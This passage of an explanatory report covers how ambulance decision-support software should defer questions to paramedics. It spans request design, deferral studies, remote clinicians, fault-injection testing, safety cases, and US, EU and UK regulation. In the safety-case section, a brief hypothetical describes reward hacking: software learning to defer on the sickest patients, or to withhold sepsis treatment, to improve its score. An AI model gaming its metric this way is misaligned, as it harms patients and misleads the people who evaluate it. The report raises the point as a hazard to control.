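The software should send a request early enough for the crew to find the answer before the decision. In the low-blood-sugar example, the crew gave glucose at 10:04 and reached the re-check at 10:20. If a finger-prick reading takes two minutes, the software should ask for it at about 10:18. Asking at 10:20 would delay the decision, and asking at 10:06 would produce a reading from before the glucose had worked.

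Some requests should wait even when they are due, for example while a paramedic is clearing an airway. The software can detect some of these moments, such as chest compressions, from the ECG signal. For the rest, the crew needs a "busy" button that holds all but the most urgent requests.

Grouping requests reduces interruptions but can add work. Suppose a patient's NEWS2 score lacks an oxygen saturation and a temperature, and the saturation alone settles the next step for half of such patients. Asking for both readings together takes one interruption and two measurements. Asking for the saturation first, and the temperature only if it is still needed, takes an average of 1.5 interruptions and 1.5 measurements. Grouping is therefore better only when an interruption burdens the crew more than a measurement does.

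It also makes sense to group questions by who can answer them. A crew member can ask the daughter about medicines, allergies and recent changes in one conversation while a colleague takes the readings. But urgent questions should not wait for a group to fill up.

Ranking determines which request appears first and how insistent it is. IEC 60601-1-8 (IEC, 2006) sorts alarms by urgency and prescribes consistent signals for them. An amendment (IEC, 2020) uses high, medium and low priority and defines "alarm flood" and "alarm fatigue". A designer could rank requests to a crew by the harm a late answer would cause. If the glucose is ready, the software would ask whether the patient can swallow before asking for his temperature, even though both values are missing.

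### What the request should contain

The crew needs to know what is missing or doubtful, why it matters now, what the software will do after each answer, and how old the relevant data are. For the breathless man, the screen could read "Nitrate: recent sildenafil use unknown. Taking both can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Last pressure 138/82, taken 3 minutes ago." Under each answer, the screen would show whether the software will propose the nitrate or advise withholding it. The crew can then spot a bad consequence before choosing an answer.

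Designers often show much less, such as a notice that the software has deferred. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of such a notice by asking 198 members of the public whether wildlife-camera photographs contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs for which a model's classification was too uncertain to use. For a quarter of the photographs, the screen showed nothing about the model. For the rest, it showed a notice that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both.

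| Information shown | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| Deferral only | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | About 56% |
| Deferral and prediction | About 59% |

The two approximate figures follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report. Knowing about the deferral improved accuracy, possibly because people concentrated harder on a photograph they expected to be difficult, though the experiment did not test this. Seeing the prediction reduced accuracy. Compared with no information, a prediction on its own lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on photographs the model had got wrong and raised it by only 5.1 points on those it had got right. People and the model tended to find the same photographs hard, so a correct prediction often repeated what people already thought, while a wrong one could more easily mislead them.

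Bondi and colleagues chose photographs of the Serengeti so that the model was right exactly half the time. They do not expect the same results with other data, uses or levels of expertise, and judging these photographs is very different from assessing a patient.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a danger in the deferral notice itself. They gave 259 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease, any combination of these or none. The clinicians treated three patients without software, then six with a model's estimate for each condition. Half the clinicians saw every estimate. For the others, the software hid the wrong estimates and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to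 you" in place of each.

| Decisions on conditions with a harmful estimate | No software | Wrong estimate shown | Deferral notice shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The last two rows use different denominators, patients without the condition in the first and patients with it in the second. Replacing wrong estimates with the notice removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have read the notice as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this. They may also have thought first of the conditions that still had an estimate. Everyone did the cases without software first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

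Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support and by 2 points among those who had. Experience or training might help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older people, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference statistically.

The breathless man could have any of these conditions. If the screen shows "heart failure: likely" and "pneumonia: model defers", the crew may stop considering pneumonia. A specific question, such as "Pneumonia not assessed: does he have a fever or a productive cough?", may remind them to check for it, although neither experiment tested such a question.

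The handover was far more sudden on Air France flight 447 in 2009. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigators, ice crystals blocked the aircraft's speed probes and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, and received no message that the computers had detected inconsistent speed measurements. The aircraft stalled and hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated the data as invalid, so the pilots could have taken the silence to mean that the danger had passed. The investigators also criticised the pilots' actions and training, and a better message might not have saved the aircraft. Ambulance software should show which sensor has failed and which functions have stopped, and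 should keep a warning active when the only change is the loss of valid data.

### Answers the crew can give

Every question about a finding needs "cannot tell" and "not possible here" as possible answers, as well as "yes" and "no". "Cannot tell" means that someone has tried and the result is unclear, so the software can suggest another method or a quieter place. After "not possible here", the software should stop asking and move to the step that the protocol sets for an unknown value.

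A proposal needs more response options than KIRETT's accept and decline buttons. A paramedic who taps "decline" might disagree with the treatment, lack the drug or have already given it. If the software treats all of these as disagreement, it may propose the same drug again. An "already done" option is especially important because crews often act before the software makes its proposal.

Extra buttons take up space and time. A crew wearing gloves could probably manage four large buttons, but not eight. No button should be highlighted in advance, since a hurried crew would tend to press the highlighted one.

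### Reaching a crew with busy hands

Sound reaches people who aren't looking at the screen, but it competes with the siren and every other alarm. Decision-support software should use the same urgency signals as the crew's monitor. Har-El's *Clause 1* explains that the alarm standard aims to let an operator recognise how urgent a problem is, whatever the device's type or brand.

Loud sounds can also frighten patients. Crew members told Bai and colleagues that they would prefer sound only for the most critical problems, with subtle tones or vibration. Vibration works in noise and does not disturb the patient, but someone must be wearing or holding the device, and a rough road could mask it. A sensible arrangement is a silent display for low-priority requests, vibration for medium-priority ones, and vibration with sound for the few that need an immediate response.

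Replying to the software is also difficult, because contaminated gloves make touch awkward and speech recognition is unreliable in heavy noise. A one-word reply from a short list should be easier to recognise than free speech, and crews could give a simple confirmation with a foot pedal or a large button on the monitor. Drug names need to be read back even when people are talking to each other. In Aachen, Germany, paramedics consult a remote physician over a voice and data link. Felzen, Beckers and colleagues (2019) report in *Utilization, Safety, and Technical Performance of a Telemedicine System* that one patient there received Bronchospasmin instead of Buscopan because the names sound alike, but suffered no side effects.

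Speaking also lets bystanders hear the exchange. Bai and colleagues note that crews may feel awkward asking a device for a protocol or dose in front of a patient. The content of a question can matter more than this awkwardness. Sildenafil, for example, is a common treatment for erectile dysfunction, and a man asked about it over a loudspeaker in front of his daughter may deny taking it even if he does. The software should show that question silently and let the paramedic choose how to ask it.

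### When nobody answers

A crew may not answer a request because they haven't noticed it, are busy, or have already dealt with the problem without touching the screen. The software cannot tell these cases apart, so it should never treat silence as "no" or as consent.

| Response | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The step can safely happen later | A needed treatment never happens |
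| Repeat the request | The crew probably missed it | More interruptions, and less attention to the next one |
| Apply a default | One option is clearly less harmful if wrong | A poor default goes unnoticed |
| Call a remote clinician | The decision needs advice or authority, and there is time | A queue or a lost connection |

The software can also use these options in sequence. For example, it might wait 30 seconds, vibrate once, show the default and then offer a call. Repeating a request more than once or twice is hard to justify unless something has changed.

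A default is what the software shows or does if no answer arrives, and each step needs its own because no single option is always safe. If nobody can say whether a patient can swallow, the default should be to withhold oral glucose. If nobody knows a child's weight during a severe allergic reaction, withholding adrenaline could be fatal. An oxygen controller that loses its signal should usually hold the current flow, since shutting off would leave a sick patient without oxygen.

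The earlier drug example, in which a missed dose was five times as harmful as a needless one, leads to the same conclusion. When asking placed little burden on the crew, it was worthwhile if the probability that the patient needed the drug was between about 0.04 and 0.59. If no answer comes, the better default is to withhold the drug when that probability is below 0.17 and to give it when it is higher. The right default therefore changes within the range where asking is worthwhile, so "if in doubt, do nothing" would often be wrong.

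If advisory software defaults to "give", the proposal just stays on the screen. A device that controls treatment needs stricter rules because its default directly affects what the patient receives. The time limit for an answer depends on the step. A question that delays adrenaline may need an answer within seconds, while one about temperature can stay open for ten minutes. The medical director should approve the default and the time limit, and the crew should see them before they take effect.

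### Calling a remote clinician

Remote help has been tested most thoroughly in Aachen, where a remote physician receives the patient's vital signs and can see pictures and video from the ambulance. *Telemedical support for prehospital emergency medical service in severe emergencies* (Kowark, Felzen and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 3,531 emergencies to either an ambulance with access to the remote physician or an ambulance and a physician sent to the scene. The trial excluded immediately life-threatening conditions, which might require hands-on treatment by a physician.

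The main outcome was any of four adverse events, such as an allergic reaction or a cardiac arrest, that independent reviewers attributed to the type of care. There was one such event among 1,544 patients in the remote group and none among 1,676 in the other. The result is compatible with at most about 0.5 percentage points more events with remote care, well below the 1.5-point limit set in advance. But the events were much rarer than the 2% or so that Kowark and colleagues had expected, which makes that limit look generous, and 220 patients in the remote group were missing from the analysis, compared with 91 in the other. In the remote group, 2.7% of patients died before hospital discharge, compared with 1.8% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

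In the one event, paramedics had cancelled the remote physician and treated the patient alone. They did not give the drug treatment that guidelines call for in a hypertensive emergency, and the patient had a cardiac arrest within 24 hours because of bleeding in the brain. Software that compared the patient's blood pressure with the protocol might have prompted the crew to call the physician. A better connection would not have helped, because nobody used it.

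Crews in the remote group judged a physician unnecessary in 57.8% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the other group, where the physician was usually already on the way or on scene. Remote physicians recorded allergies for 89% of their patients, compared with 61% for physicians on scene, and spent less time on each case (16.5 minutes compared with 28.2). Crews selected patients differently in the two groups, so these figures do not prove that remote physicians are more thorough, though the checklist on their screen may well help.

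The trial gives no figures for failed connections, but Felzen and colleagues collected them in Aachen's routine service between 2014 and 2017. In 5,220 consultations, voice failed completely in 0.3% and live transmission of vital signs in 1.9%. Physicians reported that every component failed in 18 consultations, also 0.3%. For voice calls, crews had a backup mobile phone and could use any landline, so they could often read out measurements when the data link failed. Physicians filled in the reports after consultations, so calls that never got through may be missing from the count.

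An earlier Belgian trial, the *Feasibility of AmbulanCe-Based Telemedicine (FACT) Study*, had much more trouble. It established a connection in 41 of 43 attempts, but *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* reports that six of those sessions lost the signal temporarily, for between 38 seconds and almost six minutes, and five lost it permanently. Mobile networks have improved since, but an ambulance service should measure failures on its own roads. The software should display the default for the current step while it tries to connect, so that a lost signal never leaves the crew with a blank screen.

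The amendment to the alarm standard distinguishes systems that guarantee delivery of an alarm from those that only pass on information. A message to a physician's phone only passes on information unless the software can confirm that it arrived and that someone has taken responsibility. The software therefore needs to show the crew that a physician has responded, for example with "Dr Klein has answered", rather than just that the message was sent.

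Crews must also be willing to call for advice. *Perceived benefits and limitations of remote decision-making support for ambulance clinicians* (Eaton-Williams, 2025) reports interviews with 27 participants about an advice line that advanced paramedics run for crews in one English ambulance trust. Participants considered it good for patient safety, but experienced paramedics used it least. Some of them may rarely need advice, but others may not recognise when they need it, as happened with the Aachen crew.

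### What to record

The software should save the request as it appeared on the screen, with the age of each value, the answer, the time, and any default it applied. "No answer" needs its own code. The IEC alarm standard includes clauses on logging and on disclosing delays. Both matter here because a request generated at 14:03 may not have reached the crew's screen until 14:05.

A service can use these records to improve its requests. If crews answer "not possible here" to a question on most calls, the designer should remove the question or change the path. If they answer within two seconds every time, they may be pressing a button just to clear the screen. The software should collect this data automatically, because a form about the request would interrupt them again.

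### One request in full

This example illustrates interface design and is not dosing advice. A three-year-old girl has a severe allergic reaction, and the protocol calls for 0.01 mg of adrenaline per kilogram of body weight, injected into a muscle. Nobody has weighed her. Suppose the service expects children of her age to weigh 12 to 18 kg, which gives a dose of 0.12 to 0.18 mg. Its medical director has approved 0.15 mg when the weight is unknown.

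A poor prompt sounds a loud alarm and shows:

> WARNING: INSUFFICIENT DATA
> Weight required. Continue?
> YES / NO

A better one vibrates once and shows:

> Adrenaline into muscle: weight missing
> Age 3, reported by mother 2 minutes ago
> Expected weight 12–18 kg: dose 0.12–0.18 mg
> Approved dose if weight unknown: 0.15 mg. Do not delay to find a weight.
> Does anyone know her weight?
> ENTER KG: shows the calculated dose to check
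> CANNOT TELL: keeps 0.15 mg; asks again before a second dose
> NOT POSSIBLE HERE: keeps 0.15 mg; does not ask again
> No answer in 15 seconds: 0.15 mg stays on screen

The better prompt names the drug and the missing value, so the crew doesn't have to work out what "insufficient data" refers to. It also gives the source of the fact behind the estimate and when it was recorded. If the girl's father then arrives and says she is five, the crew can see at once that the range is based on the wrong age.

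A dose of 0.15 mg is 25% above the calculated dose for a 12 kg child and 17% below it for an 18 kg child. The medical director can judge in advance whether those errors are acceptable. A paramedic should not have to do so beside a child who is struggling to breathe. A poor prompt withholds any dose until someone enters a number, which encourages the crew to make one up.

A prompt that reads only "Continue?" could mean proceeding without the patient's weight, moving on to the dose or waiting longer. A better prompt states what each answer will do and what will happen if the crew doesn't answer. Without an answer, the software neither gives the drug nor records it as given.

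The request shows the expected range before the crew replies, despite the advice to withhold the software's estimate until they have answered. Delay would be more dangerous here, and the crew is being asked for a known fact rather than a clinical judgement. Seeing the range would influence a guess made by eye, so the prompt asks only whether someone knows the weight.

The prompt still needs two checks. If someone types 51 instead of 15, the calculated dose becomes 0.51 mg. The software should ask the crew to confirm any weight outside the expected range, but not reject it, because some three-year-olds are unusually heavy. Adrenaline also comes in different strengths. A dose of 0.15 mg is 0.15 ml at 1 mg/ml but 1.5 ml at 0.1 mg/ml, so the crew should confirm the strength on the ampoule before the screen shows a volume.

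If the crew carries only a fixed-dose 0.15 mg injector, her exact weight within this range would not change what they give, so the software should propose the injector without asking for it. In either case, the software should record her weight as unknown. If it stored the 15 kg implied by the default, it could later use that figure to calculate the dose of another drug, as though someone had weighed her.

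## How deferral is tested, regulated and accounted for

Developers usually report how often their software is right when it gives an answer. That figure leaves out every decision the software hands to the crew and every request the crew does not answer in time. An ambulance service needs to know how many mistakes the crew and software make together, compared with the crew alone.

### Counting every decision

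The numbers in this example are invented. A crew working alone gets 40 of 1,000 decisions wrong. The service then introduces software that answers 850 of the 1,000 and defers the other 150.

| Who decides | Decisions | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 850 | 2% | 17 |
| Crew, after a request | 130 | 10% | 13 |
| Nobody in time, so the default applies | 20 | Unknown | 0 to 20 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **30 to 50** |

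If half of the defaults are wrong, the total is 40 and the software has brought no benefit, and if more than half are wrong, it has left patients worse off.

The software defers the harder cases, so the crew's 10% error rate on those cases does not mean that the software made them worse. Suppose they would have got 10% of the 150 deferred decisions wrong without the software. Then 15 of their original 40 errors were among those decisions and 25 were among the other 850. A buyer who compares the software's 2% error rate with the crew's overall 4% would expect the software to prevent 17 errors on the 850 decisions it answers, but it prevents 8.

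A developer can raise the software's advertised accuracy, which counts only the cases it answers, by making it defer more. At a stricter setting, it might answer 700 decisions with 1% errors (7) and defer 300, twice as many as before. If the crew answered all 300 and got 7.5% of them wrong, the total would be about 30 errors, down from 40. But the crew may not be able to handle that many requests. If they answered only 240, they would make 18 errors, and if half of the 60 defaults were wrong, that would add 30. The total would then be 55 errors, even though the software's accuracy on the cases it answered had risen from 98% to 99%.

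Some errors also do more harm than others. In the earlier drug example, a missed dose was five times as harmful as a needless one. If a needless dose counts as one unit of harm, 30 errors that include 12 missed doses do 78 units of harm. A crew that makes 40 errors, only 6 of them missed doses, does 64 units.

Small trials cannot reliably detect a small fall in errors. Researchers would need about 5,300 decisions with the software and another 5,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 4% to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level. In practice they would need more, because a crew makes several decisions on each call and those decisions are not independent.

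### Breaking the inputs on purpose

In a fault-injection test, the tester takes a case with a known correct answer, corrupts one of the inputs and runs the software again. This is the most direct test of deferral, because the tester knows which fault the software should have detected.

| Injected fault | Acceptable response |
|---|---|
| Delete the oxygen saturation and temperature from a patient with 3 known NEWS2 points | Show "3 to 9" and ask for the saturation |
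| Make a normal blood sugar reading half an hour old | Treat it as expired and ask for another |
| Change "hypoglycemia" to "hyperglycemia" in the transcript when the meter shows 48 mg/dl | Show the conflict before proposing treatment |
| Cut the link to the monitor | Name the functions that have stopped and keep existing warnings active |
| Set the saturation to 98% in a patient with carbon monoxide poisoning | None is possible from the readings alone |

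The last row belongs in the test even though the software will fail it, because the service then knows it must control this danger another way, such as with carbon monoxide alarms on the crew's bags.

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance on devices that adjust treatment automatically, lists faults that testers can start from. These include brief and persistent movement artefacts, inaccurate sensors, lost communication between components, delays, cyberattacks and combinations of faults. Testers should also run cases without faults, since software that always defers to the crew would pass every fault test.

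Deleting readings at random makes the test too easy. Testers should remove more saturation readings from patients with poor circulation, following the pattern of missing readings in the service's own records. Even then, the test excludes patients whose saturation nobody could measure, because every test case starts with a reading that someone obtained.

### Simulated calls, silent runs and live use

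Fault injection tests the software without the crew. The next step is to simulate full calls, with actors or dummies, stairs, noise and a busy second paramedic. Each crew should do some calls with the software and some without, in random order, and the software should be deliberately made wrong on some of the calls that use it. FDA warns that people's errors with automation cannot always be predicted until they use a device in realistic conditions. It recommends that clinical studies record how users respond when the device detects a fault and switches to its fallback mode. A fault after an hour of faultless operation is probably a harder test than one in the first five minutes, because the crew may have stopped checking the software.

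In a silent run, the software processes live calls but hides its output from the crew. The service later compares the output with what the crew did and what the hospital found. This exposes the software to the gaps and noise of real calls at no direct risk to patients. But nobody answers its questions, so it cannot complete a path that depends on the answers, and crews have little reason to enter data for a program they cannot see. A silent run also cannot measure how people react to the output, which matters because the Copenhagen dispatchers barely improved when they saw the alerts.

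Once the software is in use, the service should track its deferral rate, the crew's response times, overrides and harm to patients. The first three are hard to interpret alone. A rise in deferrals could come from a new batch of electrodes. A fall in overrides could mean that the advice has improved or that crews have stopped questioning it, so reviewers should examine a sample of accepted proposals as well as rejected ones. To measure harm, the service has to link its records, including those of patients left at home, to hospital and death records. It should also break the results down by age and skin colour.

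At first, the absence of reported harm is weak evidence that the software is safe. If a service has no serious harm in 1,000 calls, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

### The London dispatch failure of 1992

The best-known failure of ambulance software happened in a control room. On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service began to rely fully on a system that chose which vehicle to send. According to the official inquiry report of February 1993, the system needed almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. It did not get that information, partly because there were radio black spots and crews did not always press the right status buttons.

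The system then sent the wrong vehicles, or several to one patient, and generated exception messages faster than staff could clear them. Older messages scrolled off the screen. Callers who had waited too long rang again, which added to the load. Staff returned to partly manual working the next day. On 4 November the system froze because a programming error had gradually used up a server's memory, and the backup, which nobody had tested properly, did not take over. Newspapers blamed the delays for deaths, but the inquiry knew of no coroner's finding that a late ambulance had caused one.

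The inquiry concluded that on the first two days the system had not failed in a technical sense and had done much of what its designers intended. Deferral was part of the problem, because the software passed what it could not resolve to people and nobody had established how many such messages they could handle. Testers could have found this out beforehand by feeding the system wrong vehicle locations and counting the messages.

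### Building a safety case

A safety case uses such tests in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators first required safety cases in the nuclear industry, and later in British railways, petrochemicals and the military. Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, planned one for the Welsh Ambulance Service. They note that the developer and regulator usually have to negotiate what "acceptably safe" means, so a more modest aim is to state the remaining risks openly.

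The argument starts with a claim and a list of the ways that claim could be false. For the breathless man in the flat, the claim might be that the software will never propose a nitrate when it is not known whether he has recently taken sildenafil.

| Hazard | Control | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software stores a blank history as "no" | A separate code for "unknown" | Fault-injection runs with the answer deleted | A crew member taps "no" to clear the screen |
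| The question appears while the crew is lifting him | A "busy" button and one repeat | Simulated calls on stairs | The crew forgets to press the button |
| He denies taking the drug because his daughter is listening | A silent question for the paramedic to put privately | Simulated calls with an actor | He still denies it |

The last column matters most to the person who approves the system, because no test result removes those risks.

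The Welsh project concerned the cardiac-arrest software tested in Copenhagen, which the Danish company Corti developed. Sujan and colleagues, three of whom worked for Corti, listed general hazards that the case would have to consider, including bias, overreliance and loss of skill. Another was "reward hacking", in which a program finds an unwanted way to score well. For example, an algorithm for treating sepsis might learn not to treat the patients most likely to die, because failed attempts would not improve its score. Software scored only on the decisions it makes could similarly learn to defer to the crew on the sickest patients.

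Some callers in Wales speak Welsh, but too few cardiac arrest calls are in Welsh to provide much training data. Corti had trained the software on American and Australian English, Danish and Swedish, and was still testing it on British English. Sujan and colleagues therefore required Corti to argue, with evidence, that the system could handle calls in Welsh. They planned to test it in simulation, measuring how quickly call handlers recognised an arrest and acted, and how heavy they found the workload.

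*Information governance as a socio-technical process in the development of trustworthy healthcare AI* (Rees, Holding and Sujan, 2023) describes how negotiating access to recorded emergency calls took more than 18 months of the project's two years. The recordings could not be made fully anonymous, because a voice can identify a person. Asking for consent might have distressed callers who had witnessed a cardiac arrest. Patients' implied consent covers the use of their data for their own care, but it did not seem to cover testing software for safety. Regulators and advisers gave informal views but no formal advice.

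The parties eventually considered running Corti's software on the ambulance service's own computers, so that the recordings would stay there. Corti doubted whether a separate local copy was feasible. Rees and colleagues also saw a risk that this would shift responsibility for proving the software safe from the developer to the service, and neither organisation had done this kind of safety work before.

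The project planned 15 to 20 interviews with staff about topics such as training, the software's autonomy and how to investigate incidents. The team completed the interviews and used them to set safety requirements, according to the University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* page. The page does not report what the staff feared, and describes the safety case only as "started". The 2023 paper is about obtaining the data and presents no test results. Its practical lesson is that a service should settle access to data before it plans a silent run.

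### American rules on decision support

In the United States, software that supports clinicians' decisions is excluded from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria in federal law. It must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as an ECG trace. It must work from medical information, such as a single blood pressure reading. It must support a professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

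FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency reads these criteria. The guidance is not binding. FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. Software that proposes treatment on an emergency call is therefore unlikely to meet it. The guidance also states that urgency increases automation bias.

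FDA's examples of regulated devices include software that uses recorded findings to decide whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre, and software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm. FDA generally does not treat a single set of vital signs as a "pattern", but it does treat hourly readings of pulse and oxygen saturation as one if software analyses them for signs of deterioration. An ambulance program that tracks readings taken every five minutes would presumably fail the first criterion too. A protocol look-up tool is less likely to be regulated.

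FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that recommends a single option because only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other requirements. The adrenaline prompt for the three-year-old girl would not qualify, because the crew has seconds to decide. FDA makes the same distinction for back pain, where software that chooses a care pathway can qualify for chronic pain but not for acute pain after an injury.

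The FDA does not define "time-critical" in the guidance. Giving adrenaline is clearly time-critical, but deciding over 20 minutes whether an older woman can stay at home after a fall is harder to classify.

Software regulated as a device is still permitted, but its manufacturer must comply with device law, and the requirements depend on the risk. The part of FDA's guidance most relevant to deferral is for software that is not regulated as a device. FDA recommends that the output of such software show missing, corrupted or unexpected input values and put the most important information first. Crews need this at least as much from regulated software, so its manufacturers should follow the advice too.

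FDA's closed-loop guidance applies to devices that deliver treatment themselves, such as oxygen controllers. It would not cover KIRETT, which only changes a display. FDA recommends that manufacturers plan how the device responds to poor signals and missing data, and show users its current mode and any mode changes. A sensor may be accurate enough for a display but not for controlling treatment.

FDA also identifies a risk in automating written rules. If a clinical study adjusted an infusion once an hour according to a table, its results may not apply to a device that uses the same table every minute. Usual care may also depend on a full assessment of the patient, while the device uses only one number. A manufacturer that automates an ambulance protocol should check for both differences.

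### European and British rules

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate emergency calls, set priorities for sending ambulances, or are used for "emergency healthcare patient triage". AI software that is a medical device also counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as the law generally does for software that informs treatment decisions.

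Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An undo button that paramedics must press within two seconds while wearing gloves would meet these requirements poorly.

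These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council (2026) adopted an amendment in June that postpones them. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. A triage program that is also a medical device might fall under both categories, so its manufacturer would be prudent to prepare for the earlier date.

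Some ambulance software may fall outside the Act, because the Act's introductory text excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. KIRETT's treatment graph, which its designers modelled by hand, may be such a program, unlike the model that estimates the type of emergency, which learned from past missions. Yet an outdated blood sugar reading can lead to a wrong path through the graph as easily as to a wrong estimate from the model. Device law can still apply to the graph.

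Britain relies on device law and two clinical-safety standards for health software, which NHS Digital issued for England. DCB 0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB 0160 to organisations that deploy the software. Both require a record of hazards and a clinical safety case. This division suits deferral, because a manufacturer can show that a request for the crew's judgement appears correctly, but only the ambulance service can find out whether its crews respond.

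The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, opened its AI Airlock programme in 2024. The agency and developers use it to work out how to test AI devices for which existing methods are not well suited. Taking part does not mean a device is approved.

### When "the clinician decides"

In the Welsh protocol, the software flags a possible cardiac arrest and the call handler "bears responsibility for making a final decision". Most decision-support software comes with a similar statement. Such statements identify who makes the final decision but do not show whether that person had the information, time and authority to decide differently.

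Suppose the breathless man receives a nitrate and collapses because he had taken sildenafil. If the screen showed "recent sildenafil use unknown" and the paramedic confirmed the drug without asking him, much of the responsibility is hers. If the software had stored the blank as "no" and displayed "no contraindications found", she could still have asked, as she was trained to do, but the designer had given her a false reason not to. If a pump delivered the drug because she did not press a veto button within ten seconds, while she was holding his oxygen mask in place, it is hard to call that her decision.

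The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest operator, who takes the blame for a system despite having had little control over it (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). The name comes from the front of a car, which crumples to protect the passengers.

Liability law can discourage crews from following good advice from software. English courts ask whether a clinician acted as a responsible body of fellow professionals would have done. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argue that current American law gives physicians a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor who follows the usual standard of care is generally safe from liability, even if the software correctly recommended something else. For a paramedic, the protocol largely sets that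 standard, so a crew is safer in law rejecting good advice to depart from it than accepting bad advice to do so.

Professional bodies differ in how much responsibility they place on the individual clinician. The Health and Care Professions Council, which regulates British paramedics, expects them to exercise their own professional judgement, and using software does not remove that duty. The American Medical Association's 2019 policy places liability with those best able to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. If an organisation requires clinicians to use a system in a way that stops them from reducing the risk, the association wants the organisation to bear the liability. That would apply to an ambulance service that forbade its crews to skip a step the software had chosen.

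The association's position is more convincing on hidden gaps and very short time limits, because a paramedic cannot correct either during a call. The FDA's reasoning supports this position, although its guidance does not cover liability. If a professional in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review a recommendation, a manufacturer can hardly argue that the professional independently checked it.

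The outcome of a dispute may depend on what the crew saw. A revised EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It allows courts to order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and to presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply. A record that contains only "nitrate confirmed, 14:07" would make the paramedic appear solely responsible. A court could judge whether she had a real choice if the record also showed the full request and how long she had to answer.
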